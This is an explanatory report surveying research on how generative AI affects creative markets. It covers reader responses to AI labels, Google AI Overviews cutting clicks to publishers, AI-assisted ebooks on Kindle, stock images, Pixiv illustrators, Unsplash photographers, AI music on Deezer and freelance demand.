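Labelling a book as human-written or AI-written can change whether people want to buy it. For *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, Manewitsch, Kalb and Kaiser showed about 1,100 American adults sales pages for two new books in a genre they liked, randomly labelling one as human-written and the other as AI-written. People rated the book labelled human-written higher on every measure, said they would pay more for it and tended to choose it when the prices were equal. The gap was smaller for nonfiction.

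The best explanation for the gap was how much effort people thought the author had put in, which is a problem for authors who use AI mainly to save effort. However, the participants judged sales pages rather than whole books, and Manewitsch and colleagues report the direction of the effects but not their sizes. What people say they would pay may also be misleading. Researchers writing in Stuff (2025) concluded from an experiment that a stated preference for human work does not reliably predict willingness to pay for it.

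### What readers choose when they don't know

Readers who don't know which text is AI-generated often prefer it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 an excerpt to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) one of the models on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

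The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. The writers never judged their own work. In each pair, the judges chose the excerpt they thought was better written or closer to the author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which make the gaps look larger than they are. An odds ratio of 1.87 here means that readers picked the AI text about 58% of the time. The table converts the results to percentages.

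| How often readers chose the AI text | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on the author, quality | 58% | 70% |

Experts strongly disliked the ordinary AI text, while general readers slightly preferred its quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81, while the writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the $81 excludes the human work needed to turn raw text into a publishable novel.

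The contest favored the fine-tuned models, which had learned from everything an author had published, whereas the writers had 20 passages and a description of the style. The writers also had to imitate someone else, while novelists mostly sell their own voice. So the result is most worrying for well-known authors whose style is worth imitating. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace a good new writer, and a 450-word passage doesn't test whether a plot holds together. On the other hand, the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are old by late 2026, and experts might not reject a current model's text so firmly.

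In these studies, general readers leaned towards AI text when they didn't know its origin, while buyers who knew the origin leaned towards human books. But the studies used different texts and asked different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the label's effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their own experiment cannot show whether readers would still prefer the fine-tuned text if it were labelled. Winning a blind comparison also doesn't guarantee readers in a crowded shop, since Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books attract far less use per title than human ones.

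The label penalty gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI, and software is of limited help in catching them. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the texts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the excerpts from ordinary models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. If an author who hides AI use has a 3% chance of being caught, disclosing is the better choice only when the penalty for being caught is more than 33 times the penalty for disclosing. At a 97% chance, it needs to be only slightly larger. Labels are therefore likely to work least well for text from fine-tuned models, which readers like best.

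### Search summaries and visits to publishers

Most creators on the web also need people to find their pages. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment, in which people ran their own searches, on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes and usually places above the search results.

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer, and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. They randomly assigned 396 people to see Google as usual. For another 374, a browser extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up. Over 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

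Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times on average, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summaries the extension had hidden. The summaries cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches without a summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. According to the trade site PPC Land, a June 2026 revision of the paper put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

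The 38% loss of clicks applies only to searches where a summary appears. Across all searches, the loss is about 15%, and it will grow if Google shows summaries more often. People did not search more to make up for it, and clicks on advertisements stayed about the same, so the loss fell on ordinary websites. Nearly all of it came from searches with the summary at the top of the page.

This is close to a measurement of what Gans calls leakage, and it happens to be near the 40% in Gans's numerical example. The match is loose because Agarwal and Sen counted clicks rather than publishers' income, and a lost click isn't always a lost sale. A reader who wanted a single date from an article might have left after five seconds and earned the publisher only a little from advertisements. The sample also leaves out phones.

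People for whom the extension hid the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as everyone else. If that holds more widely, the summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites without helping searchers much. But two weeks may be too short for people to notice a small time saving, and a survey about overall satisfaction could miss it.

Agarwal and Sen sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, for every query. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. The rest clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary Google. They were probably the people who liked chat answers most, so the gap may overstate how much clicks would fall if Google moved everyone to AI Mode.

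## The book market: more titles and less revenue per title

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, but the writers don't have to live on what they sell. Amazon's Kindle store is a real market where anyone can publish an ebook without a publisher, so AI-written books have competed there with human-written ones for paying customers since early 2023. Causes are harder to establish than in an experiment, however, because authors weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

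Two studies of the store seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readers gained a little from AI-assisted books and that authors who were active before ChatGPT now publish more. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that new self-published novels earned less in 2025 than in 2023, even when they contained no AI text.

Reimers and Waldfogel have revised their paper several times, and some of the numbers changed a lot. The newest version is *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). The detailed figures below come from the May 2026 revision, which reached the same main conclusions.

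### Three times as many ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count new English-language ebooks. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in the early 2020s to over 300,000 in late 2025. Growth was fastest in nonfiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, compared with 3.1 times as many romances.

Amazon said its internal figures showed less growth than a tripling but would not share them, according to a New York Times passage that FlowingData (2026) quotes. Some of the growth also came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts monthly releases at 80,000 to 100,000 until mid-2021 and about 120,000 by late 2022.

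To estimate how many of the new books contain AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran the first 1,000 words of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, the AI-detection program described earlier. It flagged almost no books from before 2023, when almost none should have contained AI text. It flagged 23% of releases in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

The growth in releases supports these percentages. About 1.29 million ebooks came out in 2022 and 3.08 million in 2025. If AI accounted for all of the increase, 58% of the 2025 books would contain it, close to the 53% that Pangram flagged. The 47% without detected AI amounts to about 1.45 million books, more than the 1.29 million released in 2022, so AI-assisted books seem to have added to human-written ones rather than replaced them.

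### Who reads the AI books

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used customer rating counts instead, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their average star rating was also slightly lower, 4.2 compared with 4.5.

But most of this gap reflects who uses AI. Over 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for authors who were already publishing. Among the established authors, the less successful ones used AI more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to roughly 30%. The gap is also narrowing over time, probably because the models are improving.

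Chakrabarty and colleagues had better data on a narrower market. They took a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles with almost no sales. They ran the full text of 14,419 of these books through Pangram. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales up to June 2026. The table covers each book's preorders and first 90 days on sale.

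| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A novel in the bottom row earned about half as much as one in the top row. Novels with more AI text than that earned even less. Those that were more than half AI text made up 15.0% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue.

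The two teams' AI shares look inconsistent because the teams studied different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included titles that nobody buys, as well as travel guides and computer manuals, where AI text is more common than in fiction.

Novels with more than 25% AI text do poorly on average, but some are large successes. They accounted for about 20% of copies sold in spring 2026, up from almost nothing in early 2023. The best-selling one took in $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's commission.

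Readers usually don't know whether a book was written with AI. None of the 14,419 novels disclosed AI use. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers, so the penalty that AI labels carry in experiments has little chance to apply. Reviews don't help much either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers raised the suspicion of AI authorship in only 4.4% of them. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars.

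Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with more than 25% AI text, 38% in the 50 top-earning novels without any, and 19% in prize-winning literary fiction. The human bestsellers are therefore much closer to the AI ones than to the prize winners. The overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular book. Genre fiction reuses a lot of language whether a person or AI writes it, which probably makes it easier for AI to replace.

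### What readers gain and other authors lose

Reimers and Waldfogel used a standard model of how people choose among products to estimate consumer surplus, which is what books are worth to readers beyond what they pay. They estimated that AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

Readers gained little from more than a million extra books, because most of those books find few readers. More releases made no clear difference to the 200 most-rated new titles in each category and month, but readers gained from better choices further down the list. In their January 2026 draft, which didn't use AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the gain could eventually reach a quarter to a half. In the newest version, they call it modest.

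They don't report what other authors lose, but their model implies an answer. It includes a number *σ*, between 0 and 1, for how closely books compete with one another rather than with other ways to spend time and money. If AI books take a share *f* of sales, then approximately

readers' surplus is multiplied by (1 − *f*)^−(1 − *σ*), and

sales of each other book are multiplied by (1 − *f*)^*σ*.

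The approximation works when people could buy many more books than they do, which is an assumption of the model. The 2025 estimate corresponds to an *f* of about 12%. Reimers and Waldfogel tried three values of *σ*, which give the following results.

| *σ* | Gain in readers' surplus, 2025 | Implied fall in sales of each book without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.443 (their main estimate) | 7.2% | 5% |
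| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

Under the main estimate, a little over 40% of the AI books' sales replace sales of other new books, and the rest are purchases that wouldn't have happened otherwise. So the model shows both a benefit to readers and a dilution of other authors' sales. When AI books are closer substitutes for other new books, readers gain less and authors lose more. The model treats all new books as one pool, though, and an AI romance surely takes more readers from other romances than from history books. Losses in the most crowded genres could therefore be well above 5%.

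### Measuring dilution

Average revenue per book can fall without any author earning less. If 100 novels earn $1,000 each, and 100 AI novels then enter the market and earn $200 each, the average falls to $600, but the first 100 novels still earn $1,000 each. To show harm, researchers need to know how revenue changed for books written without AI.

In the most widely reported figures from Chakrabarty and colleagues, the number of novels with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, took the gap as a sign that AI books had reduced revenue per book, but the figures don't show this. Holloway, in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, misread the multiples as percentages, reporting that titles grew almost 20% and sales less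 than 10%.

Even when read correctly, the two multiples are weak evidence for or against dilution, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. In the first quarter, every book in the sample was new. By early 2026, it held 13 quarters' worth of books, most of them past their peak sales.

Suppose authors publish 1,000 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter, $300 in its second and $100 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, the sample has 1,000 novels earning $1 million. In the thirteenth, it has 13,000 novels earning $2.4 million. Revenue per novel has fallen from $1,000 to $185, even though the market hasn't changed and each new novel still earns as much as earlier ones did when they were new.

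In the real data, the total number of novels published since the start of 2023 grew 38.3-fold, about three times what steady publishing would have produced. But revenue per selling novel fell by a little over half, which is less than in the example, so the fall could come entirely from books getting older. The 8.9-fold figure doesn't measure growth in spending on fiction, because it leaves out everything published before 2023.

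Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a better test. They compared books over the same period, from preorders to 90 days after release, so novels from 2025 were not at a disadvantage for having had less time to sell than those from 2023. They counted only books that sold at least one copy. Revenue per novel fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of the eight genres, and in seven of the eight among novels without any AI text.

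The fall in revenue per book among authors who don't use AI is much stronger evidence of dilution than a fall in the overall average, because low-earning AI books can't lower an average that excludes them. Authors' choices about AI may even hide part of the fall. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors take up AI more often, so the remaining non-users should be stronger on average, and their revenue per book should rise if nothing else changes.

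However, revenue per novel rose in 2024, with and without AI text, before falling below its 2023 level in 2025. If dilution was already reducing revenue per novel in 2024, something else outweighed it.

### Other reasons revenue could have fallen

Ebooks never go out of print, so each new novel competes with every older one still on sale, a stock that was growing long before ChatGPT. Revenue per new novel may therefore have been falling for years. Comparing the first 90 days of books released between 2018 and 2022 in the same way would show whether the decline sped up once AI books arrived, and without that comparison we can only guess how much AI contributed.

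Readers may also have bought fewer novels for unrelated reasons, or authors may have cut their prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general slump by pointing to fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group of genres that AI text reached last and least. In that group, average revenue for novels without AI text rose by 35%. That fits dilution, but it is only one group out of eight, and a fashion for fantasy would produce the same result.

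They also found that novels without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales ranks in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63% in those with the most. This drop is partly to be expected, because there are always 25 places and AI books will tend to fill more of them when they make up more of the sample. The finding shows that AI books are good enough to compete for the places, but it doesn't measure lost income.

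Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations and don't claim to prove that AI caused them. Dilution is still the most natural explanation, given how many books arrived and how many of them sold. The main uncertainty is how large the dilution is. Its size also matters in court, because a judge in an American copyright case has asked for this kind of evidence.

### Kindle Unlimited

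Many self-published novelists earn much of their income from Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many of the included books as they like. Amazon pays authors from a monthly fund, in proportion to the number of pages that subscribers read. An author's payment is therefore

fund × (pages read of the author's books) / (pages read of all books).

If a $50 million fund is divided among 10 billion pages read (round numbers for illustration), each page pays half a cent, and an author earns $1.50 when a reader finishes a 300-page novel. If AI books then add a billion pages of reading and Amazon keeps the fund the same size, the author earns $1.36 per finished novel, or 9% less from the same number of readers.

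If subscribers read AI books instead of human ones, the total pages read and the rate per page stay the same, so the whole loss falls on the authors whose books they stopped reading. Amazon could prevent a fall in the rate by adding to the fund, but that wouldn't bring those readers back.

A subscription also makes it easier for an unknown book to find readers, since subscribers can borrow another book at no extra charge. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some support for this. Novels without AI text outsold those with a lot of it, but their lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited. They compared only a handful of genres, which differ in many other ways, and they don't treat the result as proof that the subscription caused the difference.

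The study's revenue figures are copies multiplied by the retail price, and its sales data don't separate borrowed books from bought ones. The figures therefore wouldn't reflect a fall in Amazon's payment per page. If that payment has fallen, authors who rely on the subscription have lost more than the study shows.

### More books, less per book

Reimers and Waldfogel also collected all 479,650 ebooks released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, including romantasy, women sleuths and sports biography. They followed authors who published their first book there between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how authors' output changes over their careers. These authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. In the newest version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable, so the extra books are ones that contain AI text.

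This doesn't contradict a fall in revenue per book. Suppose a novelist used to write two books a year that earned $5,000 each, and now uses AI to write three that earn $3,500 each. The novelist's income rises from $10,000 to $10,500, while revenue per book falls by 30%. A novelist who still writes two books a year without AI now earns $7,000, at the same $3,500 per book. Both are still publishing, so a count of releases shows no harm to either.

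The number of new books can also stay steady for a while after earnings fall, if authors are finishing books they had already started or don't yet know how badly their next one will sell.

Reimers and Waldfogel report that the average usage of human-written books stayed roughly constant through 2025, although Chakrabarty and colleagues found falling revenue. The results may differ partly because Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings in all categories, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue in fiction. The 5% loss that the model implies would also be too small to notice among the month-to-month changes in ratings. But if human-written books in general had lost a third of their readers, the ratings would probably have shown it.

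Neither team measured authors' total yearly income from their books, which determines whether they can keep writing for a living. But individual authors report losses. Holloway mentions the romance novelist Jess Michaels, who described a steep drop in sales as ChatGPT improved.

### Detection errors and pen names

Both studies depend on Pangram, an AI-text detector. Its maker reports that the latest version wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. Researchers outside the company have rated it among the most accurate detectors.

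Small errors can add up over a whole novel because Pangram splits it into many passages and classifies each one. If it wrongly flagged 0.04% of human-written passages, independently of one another, about 4% of human novels with 100 passages would have at least one flag. Chakrabarty and colleagues would count these novels as containing a little AI text. But a human novel would almost never pass the 25% mark by accident, so the group with the most AI text is quite reliable.

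AI text that Pangram misses is a bigger worry, since Pangram detected very few of the fine-tuned models' excerpts in the blind reading experiment. Novels written with such models would be counted as having no AI text. If they earn little, their growing number explains some of the apparent fall in human authors' revenue. If they sell well, the real fall is larger than it appears. Reimers and Waldfogel may also have missed AI text because they tested only the opening of each book, which is the part an author is most likely to rewrite by hand.

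Pen names make it hard to tell who is publishing. An established novelist who releases AI books under a new name looks like a newcomer in the data, so Reimers and Waldfogel would count too few AI books by established authors and too many by new ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat each name as a separate author, so they probably understate how much the most prolific people produce. Even so, they found that three-quarters of the 385 names that went on releasing novels with a lot of AI text published more each month than before.

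### Publishing at volume, and cancelled novels

Coral Hart, the pseudonym of a romance novelist, reportedly published more than 200 AI-written novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. Aftermath noted that this averages 250 copies per book, and that most of the Hart novels on the review site Goodreads have one or two stars. At a margin of $3 a copy, each book would earn $750. That is too little to justify six months of work on a novel, but it could be worthwhile if each one takes less than two days.

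Hart's explanation is that Amazon's recommendations favour authors who can release a book at least once a month, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Hart also knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up. So publishing at volume didn't start with AI, but it used to require paying ghostwriters.

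Amazon limits how quickly a person can upload books. Rogelberg gives the limit as three titles a day, while Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, gives it as ten a week. Both limits are far too high to restrict anyone who writes without AI. Krass describes Bill Johns, who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy, and aims to add ten more every week.

Traditional publishers are stricter, at least after someone complains. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and took it off sale in Britain, after an outside analysis suggested that AI had written most of it. Its author, Mia Ballard, denies using AI for the book. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) on Entangled Text, a news page run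 by a company that sells AI writing software. In the same report, Hart advises other authors not to disclose AI use.

These cases show how much an accusation can harm an author, but they are poor evidence about the market, since reporters hear about a few disputed novels and not the thousands that nobody questions. Accusing an author also requires stronger proof than a market study does. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of whole books, it would flag nearly 600 of the about 1.45 million ebooks released without AI text in 2025. An economist can ignore an error that small, but a wrongly accused author has to prove that they did not use AI. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, offered drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof. Those are probably better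 evidence than a detector's score, but not every author keeps them.

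## Images, music, freelance jobs and question-and-answer sites

Researchers who study ebooks have to guess which ones contain AI text, but several image sites require artists to label AI-generated work. AI images also arrived on these sites at a known date, and far more in some categories than in others. Economists can therefore compare changes in an affected category with changes over the same months in one that AI barely touched. Suppose that monthly uploads of human-made pictures fall from 100 to 85 in the affected category and rise from 100 to 105 in the other. Without AI, uploads in the affected category would presumably also have risen to 105, so the estimated effect is a fall from 105 to 85, or 19%. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on choosing a good comparison category.

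Paid creators can lose sales or jobs, or earn less for each one, while unpaid creators may decide to share less.

### Stock images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists buy. The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images and began accepting them about six months later. For copyright reasons, it did not allow them in branded content, meaning pictures that show real brands such as Starbucks. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords and used the 395 brand keywords as the comparison group.

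| Change relative to brand keywords, once AI images were allowed | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists per month | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

The paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for new images and 39% for sales, because it presents regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale as if they were percentages. The table converts the coefficients to percentages, but the results are still approximate because many keywords had only a few sales a month.

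For every 100 images that the marketplace would have sold without AI images, it sold about 148, roughly 68 made by humans and 80 by AI. The 32 lost sales of human-made images equal about 40% of the AI sales, close to the share that Reimers and Waldfogel's model implies for ebooks. The other 60% look like new sales, though some buyers may have come from rival marketplaces.

The marketplace charges the same for every image and pays the artist a third of the price. Competition therefore cannot lower the price, so artists lose income only through fewer sales. Before AI, 24% of new images under the unbranded keywords sold. After a drop of 5.6 points, a photographer who uploads 100 such images sells about 18 instead of 24.

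Some artists left between the announcement and the arrival of the first AI images, when uploads of human-made images were already about 14% lower. They were reacting to the announcement itself or to AI tools that clients could use elsewhere. The artists who left seem to have been weaker on average, since a program that Goldberg and Lam had trained on earlier sales rated the remaining human images slightly more saleable.

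Brand pictures are an imperfect comparison. Before AI, about 82% of them sold, compared with 24% of unbranded pictures, so the two kinds serve quite different demand. A photographer who stops photographing generic tennis balls might also switch to branded ones, which would raise uploads in the comparison group and exaggerate the estimated fall in unbranded uploads. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on the brand keywords whose pictures looked least like the unbranded ones, and the results were largely the same.

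The losses also varied by subject. Human-made uploads fell by about 17% under keywords that mostly return pictures of people, and by about 23% under other keywords. Pictures of people require a signed release from the person shown, which is awkward for an AI image that happens to resemble somebody. AI images grew fastest in small, specialised categories, and took over some of them almost completely. That helps buyers who need an unusual picture, but it removes a niche that a specialist photographer might have made a living from.

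### Illustrators on Pixiv

Viewing is free on Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese anime and manga. Most artists post there for attention, which a few turn into paid subscriptions and commissions. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) examined every post on the site around 3 October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style.

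The generator could draw a convincing single picture but often failed to keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. By November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues therefore compared about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists, who had all posted before its release. Fewer than 0.5% of these artists switched to mostly AI-generated work. Nearly all the AI pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators posted between one and two.

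Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists' over the six months to March 2023. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who usually linked to a shop or paid subscription and 9.4% for the others. The most productive 1% uploaded about 15% less, while the less productive half uploaded about 7% more, possibly because AI helped beginners with sketches.

Viewers' attention fell much further than uploads did. New bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures, fell by about 30% per illustration. The effort formula *h* = (*r* + *m*) / *k* gives a rough estimate of how much attention matters to illustrators, assuming that *r* is the reward from attention and that nothing else changed. If a 30% fall in *r* reduced effort by 10%, attention provided about a third of illustrators' reward for posting, and satisfaction provided the rest. For illustrators with something to sell, the same calculation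 puts attention's share at nearly a half.

Competition seems to explain much of the loss of attention. Kim and colleagues sorted artists by the series they mostly drew, such as *Pokémon* or *Genshin Impact*, and found that bookmarks fell more for series with more AI pictures. Uploads followed the same pattern, but it was weak enough to be chance. The illustrators most exposed to AI also changed what they made. They spread their work over more series and made less use of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured.

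The 10.1% estimate probably misses some of the damage. Kim and colleagues counted each artist only up to the month of their last post, so an illustrator who quit for good in November 2022 drops out of the data instead of counting as a zero. However, some illustrators may have started posting elsewhere. The study also covers only the first six months of one early tool. Image generators have since become much better at keeping characters consistent, so comic artists may be less safe than they were.

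### Photographers who found their work in a training set

AI pictures drew attention away from illustrators on Pixiv, so the illustrators' response doesn't show whether people object to the training itself. Peukert and colleagues' *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) comes closest to testing that. In the summer of 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers give away pictures, released 25,000 images for training AI. The set included some photographers' work and not others', and the two groups had behaved similarly until then.

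Afterwards, photographers with pictures in the set uploaded about 40% fewer new images than comparable users. They were also more likely to leave the site, but by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the loss came from people who stayed and shared less. No widely available tool could generate a usable stock photograph in 2020, so competition from AI cannot explain the early fall. The gap widened after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, written for Esade, the business school that employs one of the researchers. Both groups faced this new competition, but only the first had pictures in the training set.

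Unsplash paid these photographers nothing, so they had no pay to lose. They may have enjoyed sharing less once a company could train on the results, or they may have decided to stop giving away something that had become valuable. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual users, and people with more pictures in the set reacted more strongly than those with fewer. The affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which bars the use of its images for AI training. Their activity on Instagram didn't change, but it should have fallen if they had lost interest in photography.

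This is good evidence that people share less when their work becomes training data without their consent or any payment, but much weaker evidence that they create less. The difference matters to AI companies, which need the pictures to be available, and to readers and designers who relied on free ones. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by only about 4%, partly because most of the site's contributors weren't in the released dataset.

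Artists also move between sites in response to the sites' AI policies. A study that NYU Stern summarises found that creators became less active on a platform after it launched an AI tool, and more active on another after it banned AI work. Some of the activity lost from one site has therefore moved to another, so adding up the falls from several sites would overstate the loss of human art. Kim and colleagues say earlier studies found larger falls, of 21% to 38%, because they followed successful artists, who react most.

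### AI songs and the royalty pool

Musicians face more machine output than illustrators did, but listeners have mostly ignored it so far. Since January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has run software that detects fully AI-generated songs. At the time, it was receiving about 10,000 a day. The later figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

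| | AI tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

These percentages imply that Deezer received about 97,000 other tracks a day in November 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. As with ebooks, AI songs added to human ones rather than replacing them.

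Comparing AI songs' share of uploads (half) with their share of streams (1–3%) exaggerates listeners' indifference to them. Streams cover decades of recorded music, so new songs of any kind get a small share. Deezer also excludes all songs it detects as AI from its recommendations and editorial playlists, which it says is why their share is so low. The share could be much higher on a service that recommended AI songs like any others.

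Deezer also commissioned a survey in which 97% of 9,000 people could not tell two AI songs from one human song. But random guessing would pick out the human song a third of the time, so the high failure rate probably reflects strict scoring or a misleading choice of songs. The result doesn't prove that listeners like both kinds equally.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that up to 85% of the streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent, usually meaning that bots were playing the songs. If that rate still holds, real people's streams of AI songs make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

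Fake streams cost real musicians money because streaming services pay from a shared pool, roughly in proportion to streams. Suppose a pool of $400,000 covers 100 million genuine streams. Each stream earns 0.4 cents, so a singer with a million streams gets $4,000. A fraudster's bots then add 8.7 million streams, or 8% of the new total. The singer now gets $3,680, and the fraudster takes about $32,000. Every honest musician loses 8%, whatever kind of music they make. If the service detects the fake streams and excludes them, the singer's payment returns to $4,000.

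Deezer leaves fraudulent streams out of its royalty calculations, so it describes their effect on human artists' royalties as minimal, but that is true only of the fraud it catches. Its figures also suggest that most fake streams went to recordings other than AI songs. Fraud made up 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025, while fraudulent streams of AI songs would come to at most about 2.6%, even using AI's higher share of streams in 2026.

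AI mainly makes streaming fraud harder to notice. Michael Smith, a North Carolina man, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to wire fraud conspiracy in what Music Business Worldwide describes as the first American criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud. He agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. The Washington Times (2026) reports that streaming services would have spotted enormous numbers of plays for one song, so Smith used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and had thousands of fake accounts play them. At 0.4 cents a stream, $8 million takes 2 billion streams, or 10,000 plays for each of 200,000 songs, which would make each song look modestly successful.

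Deezer also quotes a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy and the authors' rights body CISAC that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study, and CISAC represents organisations that collect royalties, so both have reasons to stress the danger. Deezer's own streaming data doesn't yet show a loss close to that size.

### Freelance writing, translation and design

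Freelancers can set their own prices, unlike stock photographers and musicians on streaming services, so AI could reduce the number of jobs they get, their pay per job or both. Studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release mostly compared job listings from before and after it. According to Goldberg and Lam, these studies found the largest effects in writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate.

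Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork. Those in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT got about 2% fewer jobs a month than other freelancers, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. They therefore earned around 3% less per job, because of lower rates or smaller jobs. A strong record didn't protect freelancers, and the best may even have lost more.

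Clients' demand fell much more sharply than freelancers' employment. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for work that needs manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. Posts can fall more than jobs done because many posts never lead to a hire and established freelancers keep some regular clients.

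Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted job posts from a large freelancing site into 116 groups of skills. Demand for skills that AI could replace, including writing and translation, was 20% to 50% below its expected trend. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but demand for novices fell even in fields where AI helps workers.

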